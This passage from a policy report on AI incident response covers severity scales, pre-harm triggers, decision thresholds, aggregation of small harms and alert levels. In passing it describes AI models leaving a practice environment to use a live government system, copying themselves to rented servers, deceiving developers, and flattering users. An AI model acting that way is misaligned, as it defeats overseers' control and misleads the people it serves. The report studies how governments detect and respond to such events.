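A count rule avoids arithmetic on ranks. If three or more 3s make a 4, the hospital failure reaches Level 4.

The weakness of a count rule is that its result depends on how many categories the scale has. A sexual deepfake of a child could once score under malicious content, privacy and civil rights, and with MIT's three newer categories it could also score under psychological harm and child sexual exploitation. A rule designed for ten categories would therefore raise more events to Level 4 under the current 13, although the events were no worse. Anyone who adopts such a rule has to reset it whenever the categories change.

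#### Looking up the answer

The remaining option is to assign a level to each combination in advance. The lookup table in the example has three rules. Deaths combined with the failure of a critical service are at least Level 4. A financial loss on its own counts one level lower than its rating. In every other case, the highest rating applies.

This is the only method of the four that separates the trading fault from the two events in which people died, because its author decided that money lost by one firm is not a crisis. A finance ministry might disagree. Gomez and colleagues warn that putting very different harms on one scale always involves value judgements, and that harms which are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, tend to outweigh the others. A lookup table still depends on such judgements, but it lets officials argue about them before an emergency.

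A complete table would be too long to write, since ten categories with five levels each produce 9,765,625 combinations. Grouping the categories into harm to people, harm to services and harm to property would reduce this to 125. Keeping the highest rating as a minimum and adding a short list of combinations that raise it would be simpler still. The list could also account for who was harmed. Gomez and colleagues point out that existing scales give the same rating whether a chatbot reinforces the delusions of a healthy adult or of someone with psychosis.

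At least one other published design combines harms by formula. Singh's *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification* starts from the worst harm, adds progressively smaller amounts for the others, and converts the total into one of five levels. The document is a defensive publication, meant to stop anyone from patenting the method. The hospital failure would score higher than an event with a single 3, but whether it reached Level 4 would depend on the settings.

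Weak evidence or an unfinished investigation can lower Singh's score but never raise it. Evidence is weakest in the first hours of an emergency, so the score would tend to be lowest when officials most need to decide. The design partly makes up for this by requiring human review when confidence is low.

### The missing federal score

The October guidance that NIST wrote with the NSA and CISA leaves companies to score their own control incidents for now. The agencies list "Incident Severity Scores" among the areas for future work.

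They do indicate that a score might reflect which uninstructed actions the agent took and how far it affected systems inside or outside the company. They add that some of the practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Without a score, developers therefore also have to guess which practices apply to a minor incident.

Rating the agent's actions would fill a gap in the harm scales. The 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's model filed would get a 1 in nearly every MIT category because they did almost no damage. A score that also counted the model's actions, leaving its practice environment and using a live government system, could rate the incident higher. It could also give a higher rating to the model that copies itself to rented servers. The three agencies have not yet said how much weight to give the actions relative to the damage, which is the hardest part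 of designing such a score.

NIST also held a workshop on AI incident management in May, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November as an internal report, IR 8621. The bulletin that announced the report, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists plans to update the agency's general guide to cyber incident response and to explore new resources for model developers. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the current US administration's term for AI.) It also mentions evidence collection, information sharing, and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users. The listed plans don't include severity scores, and the bulletin gives no dates.

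## Triggers that act before harm is confirmed

On MIT's scale, a model that has copied itself to rented servers keeps the lowest rating until it hurts someone. A pre-harm trigger would escalate the event earlier, based on the harm that could follow. But most events that look alarming cause no harm, so a government that adopts such triggers has to decide how many false alarms it will accept.

### Why confirmed harm can come too late

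A rule that requires confirmed harm works only if someone connects the harm to the incident that caused it. Suppose a developer's security logs show that someone has copied the weights of its most capable model. The developer cannot see the thief running the model elsewhere, removing its safeguards and asking it for help with a pathogen. Months later, doctors in another country may treat patients with an unusual infection, but they would have no reason to connect it with the theft.

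Help with a weapon raises the same problem. A developer can read a conversation in which its model explains how to make a toxin, but cannot see whether the user later makes one.

Gomez and colleagues set three conditions that together justify escalating before harm:

1. There is little time in which to intervene.
2. Severe, irreversible harm is highly probable if nobody acts.
3. No single actor can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself.

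The theft of weights clearly meets the conditions on time and visibility, since the thief can copy the weights and nobody can recall the copies. It is less clear that severe harm is highly probable, because the thief may only want to sell cheap access to the model, and the developer would not know the thief's intent. Yet under its own procedure, the team escalates every leak of weights, regardless of intent. The procedure seems a better guide than the condition on probability, because a modest probability can justify action if the possible harm is large enough.

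Current AI law has almost no triggers that act before harm is confirmed. Gomez and colleagues found only one that clearly does, the clause in SB 53 on models that deceive their developers.

### The model from public health

Health officials have used pre-harm triggers for almost two decades. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about events that might become international emergencies. Annex 2 has a flow chart for deciding which events qualify.

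Four diseases always qualify, even with only one patient: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. Smallpox no longer circulates in nature, so a single case would mean the virus had escaped from a laboratory or someone had released it.

For any other event, officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
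- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. If fewer than two answers are yes, officials reassess the event when they learn more. Officials must always use the four questions to assess some diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola. WHO's Director-General decides separately whether to declare an emergency.

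Officials can notify WHO before anyone has died. A few travellers with an unexplained illness could qualify for notification because the illness is unexpected and could spread. Officials don't have to estimate a probability, and an event can count as "serious" if it has the potential for a high impact.

Gomez and colleagues modelled their immediate triggers on the list of diseases. The four questions could also work for AI if the last one asked about restrictions on the AI product:

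| | A faulty model disrupts hospitals and is also on sale abroad | A thief copies a model's weights | A model files 20 incomplete visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, or potentially so? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Significant risk of spread to other countries? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Significant risk that other countries restrict the product? | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
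| **Notify?** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

A developer would have to report the hospital failure before any patient was hurt, and the theft before anyone misused the model.

However, the question about unusual events would work poorly for AI. Health officials know roughly how many cholera cases to expect in a given place and season, but nobody has comparable figures for AI agents. Almost any AI event can look unusual, so in practice one more yes would be enough. The people answering may also prefer to say no, because a government may fear trade restrictions and a developer may fear having to withdraw its product.

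### How likely must a crisis be?

Annex 2 sets a low bar for notification, which costs little. Activating crisis arrangements costs more, and decision theory offers a simple rule for when it is worthwhile. Let *F* be the cost of a needless activation, *M* the net loss from failing to activate when the crisis is real, and *p* the probability that it is real. If officials activate, their expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If they do not, it is p × M. Activating is better when

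p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

Meteorologists use an equivalent rule, the cost-loss model, to decide whether an uncertain frost justifies salting the roads.

Suppose a needless activation costs $1 million, mostly in staff time and interrupted business. A real crisis would cost $500 million, and an early response would prevent $50 million of that. Subtracting the $1 million cost of responding gives an *M* of $49 million, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%. At that probability, activating and waiting have the same expected loss of $980,000.

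*M* includes only the harm that activation would prevent. If ministries could do nothing about a stolen model, activating would waste money, however certain the crisis was.

With a 2% threshold, if every event had exactly a 2% chance of being a real crisis, officials would on average activate needlessly 49 times for each correct activation. The 49 false alarms would cost $49 million, the same amount the correct activation would save. A minister might struggle to defend the rule after the tenth false alarm, even though it would be working as intended.

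The threshold changes a great deal with the two costs:

| Situation | F ($ million) | M ($ million) | Activate above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| The avoidable loss is ten times larger | 1 | 490 | 0.2% |
| The avoidable loss is ten times smaller | 1 | 4.9 | 17% |
| False alarms make each needless activation costlier | 5 | 49 | 9% |
| False alarms also make the response less effective | 5 | 20 | 20% |

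#### When the loss is uncertain

Officials will rarely know *M*, even to within a factor of ten. The rule then uses the average loss, weighted by probability, and the most likely loss can be a poor substitute. Suppose *M* has a 90% chance of being $19 million and a 10% chance of being $319 million. The average is still $49 million, so the threshold is still 2%. Officials who used only the likelier figure would set the threshold at 5% and wrongly do nothing about an event with a 3% chance of becoming a crisis.

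Extreme scenarios can also distort the rule. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion loss adds $1 billion to the average loss and lowers the threshold to about 0.1%. Almost any rumour would then justify an activation, and whoever imagined the worst scenario would in effect make the decision. A government using the rule for AI would need to decide in advance which scenarios are credible enough to include.

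#### When false alarms pile up

The cost of a false alarm includes its effect on how companies respond to later alarms. After five needless calls, a company may send a junior lawyer to the sixth instead of the engineers who understand the model. In the table, this raises *F* from $1 million to $5 million and lowers *M*, because a response without the right engineers prevents less harm. The threshold rises from 2% to 20%. A government that started with a very low threshold could therefore need a much higher one a few years later.

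Acting before harm is confirmed is easier to justify when the early steps cause little disruption. A confidential call between three agencies is far less disruptive than a public warning, so it is worth making at a much lower probability of harm.

#### When waiting is an option

The formula assumes that officials must decide now. If an hour's delay would do little damage and might show whether the alarm is real, they should usually wait. This is why the condition about limited time matters so much in the list by Gomez and colleagues. When officials can't safely wait for better evidence, they have to act on their current estimate of the probability.

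### Deciding before release what will count

An official on duty probably can't tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, but companies and governments can decide in advance which events will count as warnings. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes such a system for the United States, including the 24-hour reporting rule mentioned earlier.

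Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The case might start with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims would support this one, such as the claim that the model cannot help someone without cybersecurity expertise attack critical infrastructure. The company would support the narrower claims with test results, such as an experiment in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it.

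An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the company discovered someone using the model as a coach for an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, even if no one lost power. The agency could then investigate the causes and require all relevant AI providers to improve their safeguards.

Other dangerous industries already report such early warnings. In 2024 an American nuclear operator notified its regulator because a secondary containment facility had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor core would melt. American laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if it infects nobody.

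Ortega prefers this definition to the OECD's test of whether an event "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. An engineer at an AI company may know too little about water treatment to judge what is plausible, but can check an event against a claim the company has already written down.

The definition would also encourage companies to make as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". That would bring back much of the vagueness, because an engineer would again have to judge what is unacceptable. Ortega also does not specify how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. If one suspicious conversation were enough, a company with hundreds of millions of users might have to report constantly, and the agency would have a growing number of false alarms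 to deal with.

The proposal covers only public models, although Ortega notes that companies could in principle write cases for internal use too. It would therefore not cover a break-out by an unreleased model during testing. It would also not cover the hospital malfunction, since a model that misreads dates is unlikely to contradict anything in a national security case.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

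On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

Probably no reporting law required them to do so. Nobody had suffered any of the harms listed in the EU's AI Act, and a discovery made during testing does not fit any of California's four kinds of critical safety incident. The discovery was not obviously a control incident either, because the companies were deliberately testing what their models could do in cryptography.

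#### What the companies and the government did

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private discussions to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast in the relevant mathematics. The administration asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it.

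The public warning followed on 2 December, when the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Eight technology companies endorsed the push the same day. A cryptography researcher quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) called such a warning "quite rare". The government was speeding up an existing programme. An executive order in June had given agencies until 2035 to finish the move (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

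| Step | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Detection | The companies found the weaknesses "in recent months" and are withholding the exact dates |
| Report | They told the government before the public, and private talks began in the summer |
| Rating | Agencies assessed the threat in words, and no severity level has been reported |
| Activation | No coordination group or emergency declaration has been reported |
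| Action | The government asked for a pause and issued guidance; the companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security and sped up their own move to the new standards |
| Standing down | Not yet: the two companies aim to finish their own move in the first half of 2027 |

The companies are withholding the discovery dates, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported. They have a stronger reason to keep their methods secret, since publishing them could help attackers.

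#### No formal level on the public record

Neither the companies' statement nor the Axios accounts of that week mention a level on the US cyber severity schema, a Unified Coordination Group or a declared emergency, though officials may have rated the discoveries in private. In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. That assessment would probably correspond to Level 2 or lower on the cyber schema, below the level that triggers national coordination.

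In practice, though, the government did much of what a coordination group would do. Several agencies worked with the companies, agreed on what to say and asked for restraint. They had no published threshold, so outsiders can't tell what would have made them act sooner or do more. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. In effect, the government is screening models before they cause harm, using unpublished criteria.

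#### How the triggers would have worked

The discoveries would not have set off any of the immediate triggers that Gomez and colleagues propose, since nobody had leaked a model's weights, lost control of a model or used one to build a weapon. At most, their near-miss criterion might have produced an alert. Countries seem to have shared some information, because *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that British officials confirmed the discovery within a day.

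Ortega's rule would not have applied either, because the models had not been released. The findings would have mattered later, when the companies had to write a national security case and could no longer claim that their models posed no threat to encryption.

The adapted Annex 2 questions would have worked best. The discoveries were potentially serious and certainly unusual, and the same cryptography is used worldwide, so three of the answers would have been yes. The companies would have had to send a notification as soon as they had assessed what they found.

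#### What a public warning cost

Telling the government in private had a low *F*, but warning the public had a much higher one. The same day that the joint statement played down the immediate danger, the NSA's announcement described a "significant threat". Both could be true, since an attack may be unlikely now but very damaging later. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read in future. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger without a common scale to express this. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and a US official told people that they did not have to hoard food.

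Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that replacing encryption in a rush would cost more than a planned replacement and could take important systems offline. He also criticises the official silence, which left the public to rely on hints from people who may not have known the facts. NIST (2026), which sets the civilian encryption standards, waited until 3 December to comment. It told organisations to speed up the move to new encryption, starting with high-risk systems, and to act with urgency and care.

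A public warning can also increase the danger, because rivals who learn that a weakness exists have more reason to look for it. The simple formula omits this risk. Officials would have to subtract it from the benefit of warning people, which supports telling the government first and withholding the methods.

#### Whether to stop the research

The government may go further. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on such research by AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, summarises a Reuters report that the rules could require security clearances and let the agency see findings first. According to the same report, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused the work, although VandeHei wrote a day earlier that it was unclear whether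 all of them had.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue in their statement that testing for weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who says that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause is therefore most useful when other laboratories are years behind, because it keeps a dangerous method out of reach while organisations replace their encryption. If other laboratories are only months behind, a pause gains little time and could leave defenders unaware of the next weakness.

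## Adding up many small harms from one AI model

An AI model can do serious damage without causing any single event that looks worth reporting. Suppose the hospital model misreads only one date in several thousand. One clinic loses a dialysis slot, and a clerk in another town finds two patients with the same scan appointment. Each hospital fixes its problem in ten minutes and has nothing to report under EU or Californian law. But if the model runs in six hundred hospitals for half a year, some patients will miss treatment they needed because of a fault the developer could correct in an afternoon.

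An aggregation rule lets officials treat many small harms from one AI model as a single incident when they rate severity. A workable rule needs a test for a shared cause, a time window for counting events together, and a combined measure of harm. The US cyber directive allows officials to rate a "group of related cyber incidents" but has no test for "related" and no time window. AI law provides even less for aggregation. SB 53 ties catastrophic risk to a single incident, and Gomez and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act mentions effects that spread "at scale across the value chain" but has no rule for counting them.

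### The EU's rules for recurring incidents

The EU already has aggregation rules for financial firms and some digital companies. Financial firms fall under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out the detailed tests. An incident is "major" and must be reported if it affects critical services and meets at least two of six thresholds, which cover clients and transactions, reputation, duration, geographical spread, data losses and cost. A malicious break-in that may lead to data losses does not need to meet a second threshold.

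Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

- they occurred at least twice within six months;
- they have the same apparent root cause;
- they collectively meet the test for a major incident.

Suppose a bank with 900,000 customers, all in one country, uses an AI model to screen payments for fraud. In March and again in June, the model blocks legitimate payments for about an hour.

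| | March | June | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers affected (threshold: over 10% or over 100,000) | 60,000 | 55,000 | 115,000 |
| Cost (threshold: over €100,000) | €40,000 | €70,000 | €110,000 |
| Repeated complaints from different customers (enough for the reputation threshold) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Thresholds met** | **1** | **1** | **3** |

Neither fault is major alone, but the bank must report the two together. All but the smallest firms must check for such patterns every month. The article on recurring incidents does not specify whether a customer who lost access both times counts once or twice, which could determine whether a closer case must be reported.

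The rule under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers cloud providers, data centres, search engines, social networks and other digital companies. It has the same six-month window and the same test for cause, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024). But companies add up only their own direct financial losses. The limit is €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower, according to Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive*. If a fault in a cloud service made hundreds of patients miss their appointments, the harm to them would not count towards the total unless the company had to pay for it.

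Both rules also apply only within a single company. If the same fraud model fails once at each of forty banks, no bank has had two incidents, so none has a recurring incident to report. The supervisor would not see the pattern, because it does not receive reports of minor incidents. The developer might see it, but DORA makes the banks responsible for the monthly check.

Gomez and colleagues' procedure groups events across companies. It sorts shared causes into technical, capability and contextual ones, and sets different time windows for them. For a model with millions of users, a threshold of "at least twice within six months" excludes very little because almost any fault will recur within hours. The result therefore depends on the length of the window and the measure of harm.

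### How long to keep counting

Suppose a national patient-safety office receives an average of 10 reports a day about lost appointments, and a faulty update raises the average to 16. If people report independently, the standard deviation, which measures how far the daily number typically strays from the average, is the square root of that average. Before the update, that is √10, or about 3.2. A common rule is to raise an alarm only when the number is more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means 20 or more reports. A typical day after the update, with 16 reports, would not trigger the alarm. About one day in five would, by chance, but an official who saw one high day among ordinary ones might well wait before acting.

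Over a week, the office expects 70 reports and receives 112. The standard deviation for a week is √70, or about 8.4, so the excess of 42 is about 5 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce such a week about twice in a million. A longer window makes the excess easier to detect because the excess grows in proportion to the number of days, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

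| Window | Reports expected | Reports received | Excess in standard deviations | The same, if the variance is four times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 16 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 days | 30 | 48 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 week | 70 | 112 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 days | 100 | 160 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The last column may be closer to how people report. A news story might prompt readers to complain about something that happened a month ago, or a hospital might send its whole backlog in one morning. If such clustering makes the variance four times larger, the standard deviation doubles, and the office needs ten days instead of three to reach its limit.

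The week's excess is then only 2.5 standard deviations, which chance produces roughly once in 160 weeks. An office that watched 200 models and acted on every excess of that size would average more than one false alarm a week. Waiting longer also helps less when the disturbance lasts for weeks, as a newspaper campaign might.

### Why a shared fault makes bad days worse

Harms from one model can also cluster because all its users depend on the same software. If a million people use a model and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm on a given day, the expected number of harms that day is 10. If the harms are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, and a day with more than 20 is rare.

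Now suppose the harms are very slightly correlated, so that harm to one user makes harm to the others a little more likely. For *N* users, a harm probability *p* and a correlation *ρ* between any two users,

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

With a correlation of 0.0001, the part in square brackets is about 101. The variance rises from 10 to about 1,010 and the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32, while the average stays at 10. A model that harms nobody on ten days out of eleven and about 110 people on the eleventh would fit these figures.

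With a million users, a correlation of only about 0.000003 between users would produce the fourfold variance in the table above. Nobody would notice such a small correlation by comparing two users, but its effect adds up over about 500 billion pairs.

A health service that can treat ten extra patients every day may not be able to treat 110 in one morning. When one model serves a whole country, the harms it causes can happen all at once, so a government that looked only at the yearly total would underrate them compared with the same amount of harm from a hundred unrelated products.

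### Counting the Grok images

The clearest real case of many small harms from one cause began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Gomez and colleagues give a peak of about 6,700 images an hour, a figure they credit to the research group AI Forensics.

The same number had appeared months earlier in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the images that Grok's account posted on X over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found that an average of about 6,700 an hour were "sexually suggestive or nudifying". The count is based on what the images looked like, so some may show people who had consented.

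*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives two estimates for longer periods. The New York Times used AI models to classify 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images.

| Who counted | Period | Sexualised images | Average per hour |
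|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 5–6 January | About 161,000 | 6,700 |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | At least 1.8 million, counting only women | About 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Just over 3 million | About 11,400 |

Both longer counts have higher averages, so 6,700 was probably not the peak. The figures for children are less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000, but sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. None of these estimates includes the number of people pictured, which might be a better measure of harm than the number of images, since one user can make forty images of the same woman.

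The images came from one feature of one product, so they would have been easy to count together under an aggregation rule. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. That increase would have exceeded any reasonable limit on abnormal growth long before 8 January, when X restricted the feature to paying users.

X's complaints system dealt with posts one at a time. Two strangers altered a student's picture, and she told Bloomberg that she and her friends reported the images and never got an answer. When she reported another post by one of the strangers, X found no violation of its rules.

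Since December 2026, an EU ban on AI nudification tools has made counting harms less important, because regulators can act against the tool itself. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed new rules, because she thinks the Digital Services Act's systemic risk framework should already have helped prevent the scandal.

### What 0.07% of ChatGPT users means

Gomez and colleagues' other case of small harms uses a figure of 500,000 ChatGPT users a week, taken from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI separately estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

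Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the two rates correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap. The 500,000 figure covers only psychosis and mania, although Gomez and colleagues describe it as including suicidal thoughts.

Neither estimate measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. Among 800 million people, many would have symptoms of psychosis or mania in any week even without chatbots. The 0.07% may include people who were already ill, people the chatbot made worse, and people it persuaded to see a doctor.

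Many of the flagged users may not be ill. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 1 user in 10,000, or 80,000 people, has such symptoms. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else would flag 72,000 people correctly and about 480,000 wrongly. The measured rate would be about 0.07%, seven times the true rate. If the detector instead missed most real cases, the measured rate could be too low.

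Adding up the weekly figures would not help, because the same person may appear in many of them. To estimate the harm, researchers would need a comparison, such as similar people who do not use the chatbot, or the same users before and after an update.

### Events and lasting conditions

Unlike the hospital failure, which starts on a Sunday night and eventually ends, distress among chatbot users has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a "standing condition". Criteria designed for events work badly for such harm, because if a constant condition counts as a trigger, the alarm never stops, and otherwise officials never hear about it.

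Tolerance monitoring, the remedy they propose, comes from finance. Banks expect some fraud every month and escalate only when losses exceed a set limit. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how often a harm occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects. If OpenAI's 0.07% became 0.10% in the week after an update, about 240,000 more people would be showing possible signs of crisis. That would be a good reason to investigate, even though nobody knows how many of the original 560,000 the chatbot had affected.

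The comparison works only if the company measures the same way both times, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Companies also measure different things. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for "disempowerment potential", a category that only partly overlaps with OpenAI's. It found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Gomez and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on categories, then monitor continuously, and only then set tolerances. If each developer sets its own baseline, nobody can tell whether a level one company treats as normal would alarm another.

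Tolerance monitoring can also make a bad situation look normal, because a severe but steady harm never triggers it. It can miss a slow rise too. If a company compares each month with the previous one and escalates at a 10% increase, a harm that grows by 5% a month will never trigger escalation, even though it will be 80% more common after a year. Comparing each month with a fixed reference period would catch the slow rise, and an absolute ceiling would catch harm that is already too high. Gomez and colleagues include sustained increases and threshold crossings among their triggers but do not propose figures.

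### Finding a pattern in people's reports

Developers do not have to be the only source of data. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users, encouraged some to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, attribute this response partly to luck, because the flattery affected almost everyone and was easy to joke about online. Around the same time, accounts of severe delusions after weeks of chatting spread on Reddit but led to no comparable action.

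Dai and colleagues propose permanent systems that collect people's reports about one AI product and look for patterns. The US vaccine reporting system already works this way, with officials checking whether reports of a side effect are unusually frequent. The US consumer finance regulator instead passes each complaint to the company involved. Researchers have found worrying trends in its database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from those findings.

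*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical test for such reports. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all the product's users. If a group is heavily overrepresented, its members are probably suffering more harm, unless they report more readily.

One experiment used American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The test would have singled out men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and late April 2021, depending on the settings. This is encouraging, but the side effect to look for was already known. The other experiment used real mortgage data with simulated complaints. The test usually found groups with a higher risk, but it sometimes needed thousands of complaints. In one version, where people without a strong grievance were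 most likely to complain, the first group it flagged had on average only a 5% higher risk than the population as a whole.

The test looks for differences between groups, so it would miss a fault that harmed everyone equally. But a regulator could treat the users of a new model version as a group. Suppose 20% of hospitals have received an update and they send 45% of the complaints about lost appointments, so they are overrepresented by a factor of 2.25. If they are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average hospital to report a given problem, their true rate of lost appointments is at least 2.25 / 1.25 = 1.8 times the average. This works only if the developer releases the update in stages, because if every customer gets it at once, there is no group to compare.

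The test also allows for repeated checking. In the earlier example, an office that applied the three-standard-deviation limit every day would get a false alarm about every ten months. Dai and colleagues set their threshold so that the chance of ever wrongly flagging a group stays below a chosen level, 10% in their experiments. Their guarantee covers only whether a group is overrepresented in the reports, and coordinated complaints could still cause that overrepresentation.

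### Proving the cause and getting the data

A company could object that nobody has shown its model caused any particular harm. Gomez and colleagues accept that causation is often impossible to show for a single conversation, since nobody can know how a distressed person would have fared without the chatbot. It can be easier to show from totals. No one can say which of the 112 reports in the bad week came from the faulty update, but the total is about 42 more than the office would normally expect. Officials would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a news story or a new complaint button. They could check, for example, whether reports about other models rose in the same week.

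Defining a shared cause is harder. Counting every harm connected with ChatGPT as one incident would always produce a total that looks like an emergency, while grouping only identical errors would leave the small harms separate. DORA's phrase "same apparent root cause" is a useful compromise because a firm can start adding up harms before it has finished investigating. For AI, it may be best to start by grouping harms by model version or feature, since a developer can withdraw either. This would also answer the argument that X's users were responsible for the Grok images, because although users typed the requests, one feature made it possible to fulfil millions of them.

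Access to data is the most serious practical obstacle. Gomez and Machado argue that spotting patterns across developers requires shared definitions, compatible formats and agreements to exchange data. For a single company's models, Dai and colleagues compare reporting systems run by the developer with those run by an outside body. The developer knows when it changed the model and can fix it, but it can also ignore what it finds. An outside body can apply pressure but knows little beyond the reports, and independent monitoring projects often run out of money.

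A regulator could start by extending DORA's monthly check to AI developers, requiring them to add up incidents across all the customers of a model version and to count harm to users as well as their own costs. The hospital developer would then have to combine minor complaints from six hundred hospitals into one total. It could do so only if the hospitals, or the firm that sells them the software, passed those complaints on. A public reporting channel would let the regulator check the developer's totals.

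## Alert levels tied to government actions

After rating an event, officials can use an alert level to tell people what to do about it, provided they have already agreed on a condition for entering the level, a named lead, a list of actions and a condition for leaving it. If no lead is named, agencies spend the first hours working out who is in charge. A level with no exit condition tends to stay in force until people stop noticing it.

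Most scales lack at least one of the four. The US cyber schema, for instance, triggers the same coordination arrangements at Levels 3, 4 and 5.

### Nuclear plants

American nuclear power plants come closest to having all four. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, adopted the present classes in 1980. In the accident at Three Mile Island the year before, managers took more than three hours to declare a general emergency. NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines each class by conditions at the plant and by the purpose of declaring it. The last column below gives one example from the industry's standard scheme, the loss of electricity to safety equipment.

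| Class | What is happening | What the declaration sets in motion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety could decline, but nobody expects a release that needs action outside the plant | Staff get ready and begin the first steps of a response | Power from outside the plant fails for 15 minutes |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could; any release would be far below federal limits | Emergency staff stand by and outside authorities get current information | Only one source of power remains for 15 minutes |
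| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed, or probably will | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, evacuation staff report for duty and the public gets updates | All sources fail for 15 minutes |
| General emergency | The reactor core is suffering substantial damage or soon will, or attackers have taken physical control from the staff | Protective actions for the public, planned in advance, begin | All sources have failed and are unlikely to return in time |

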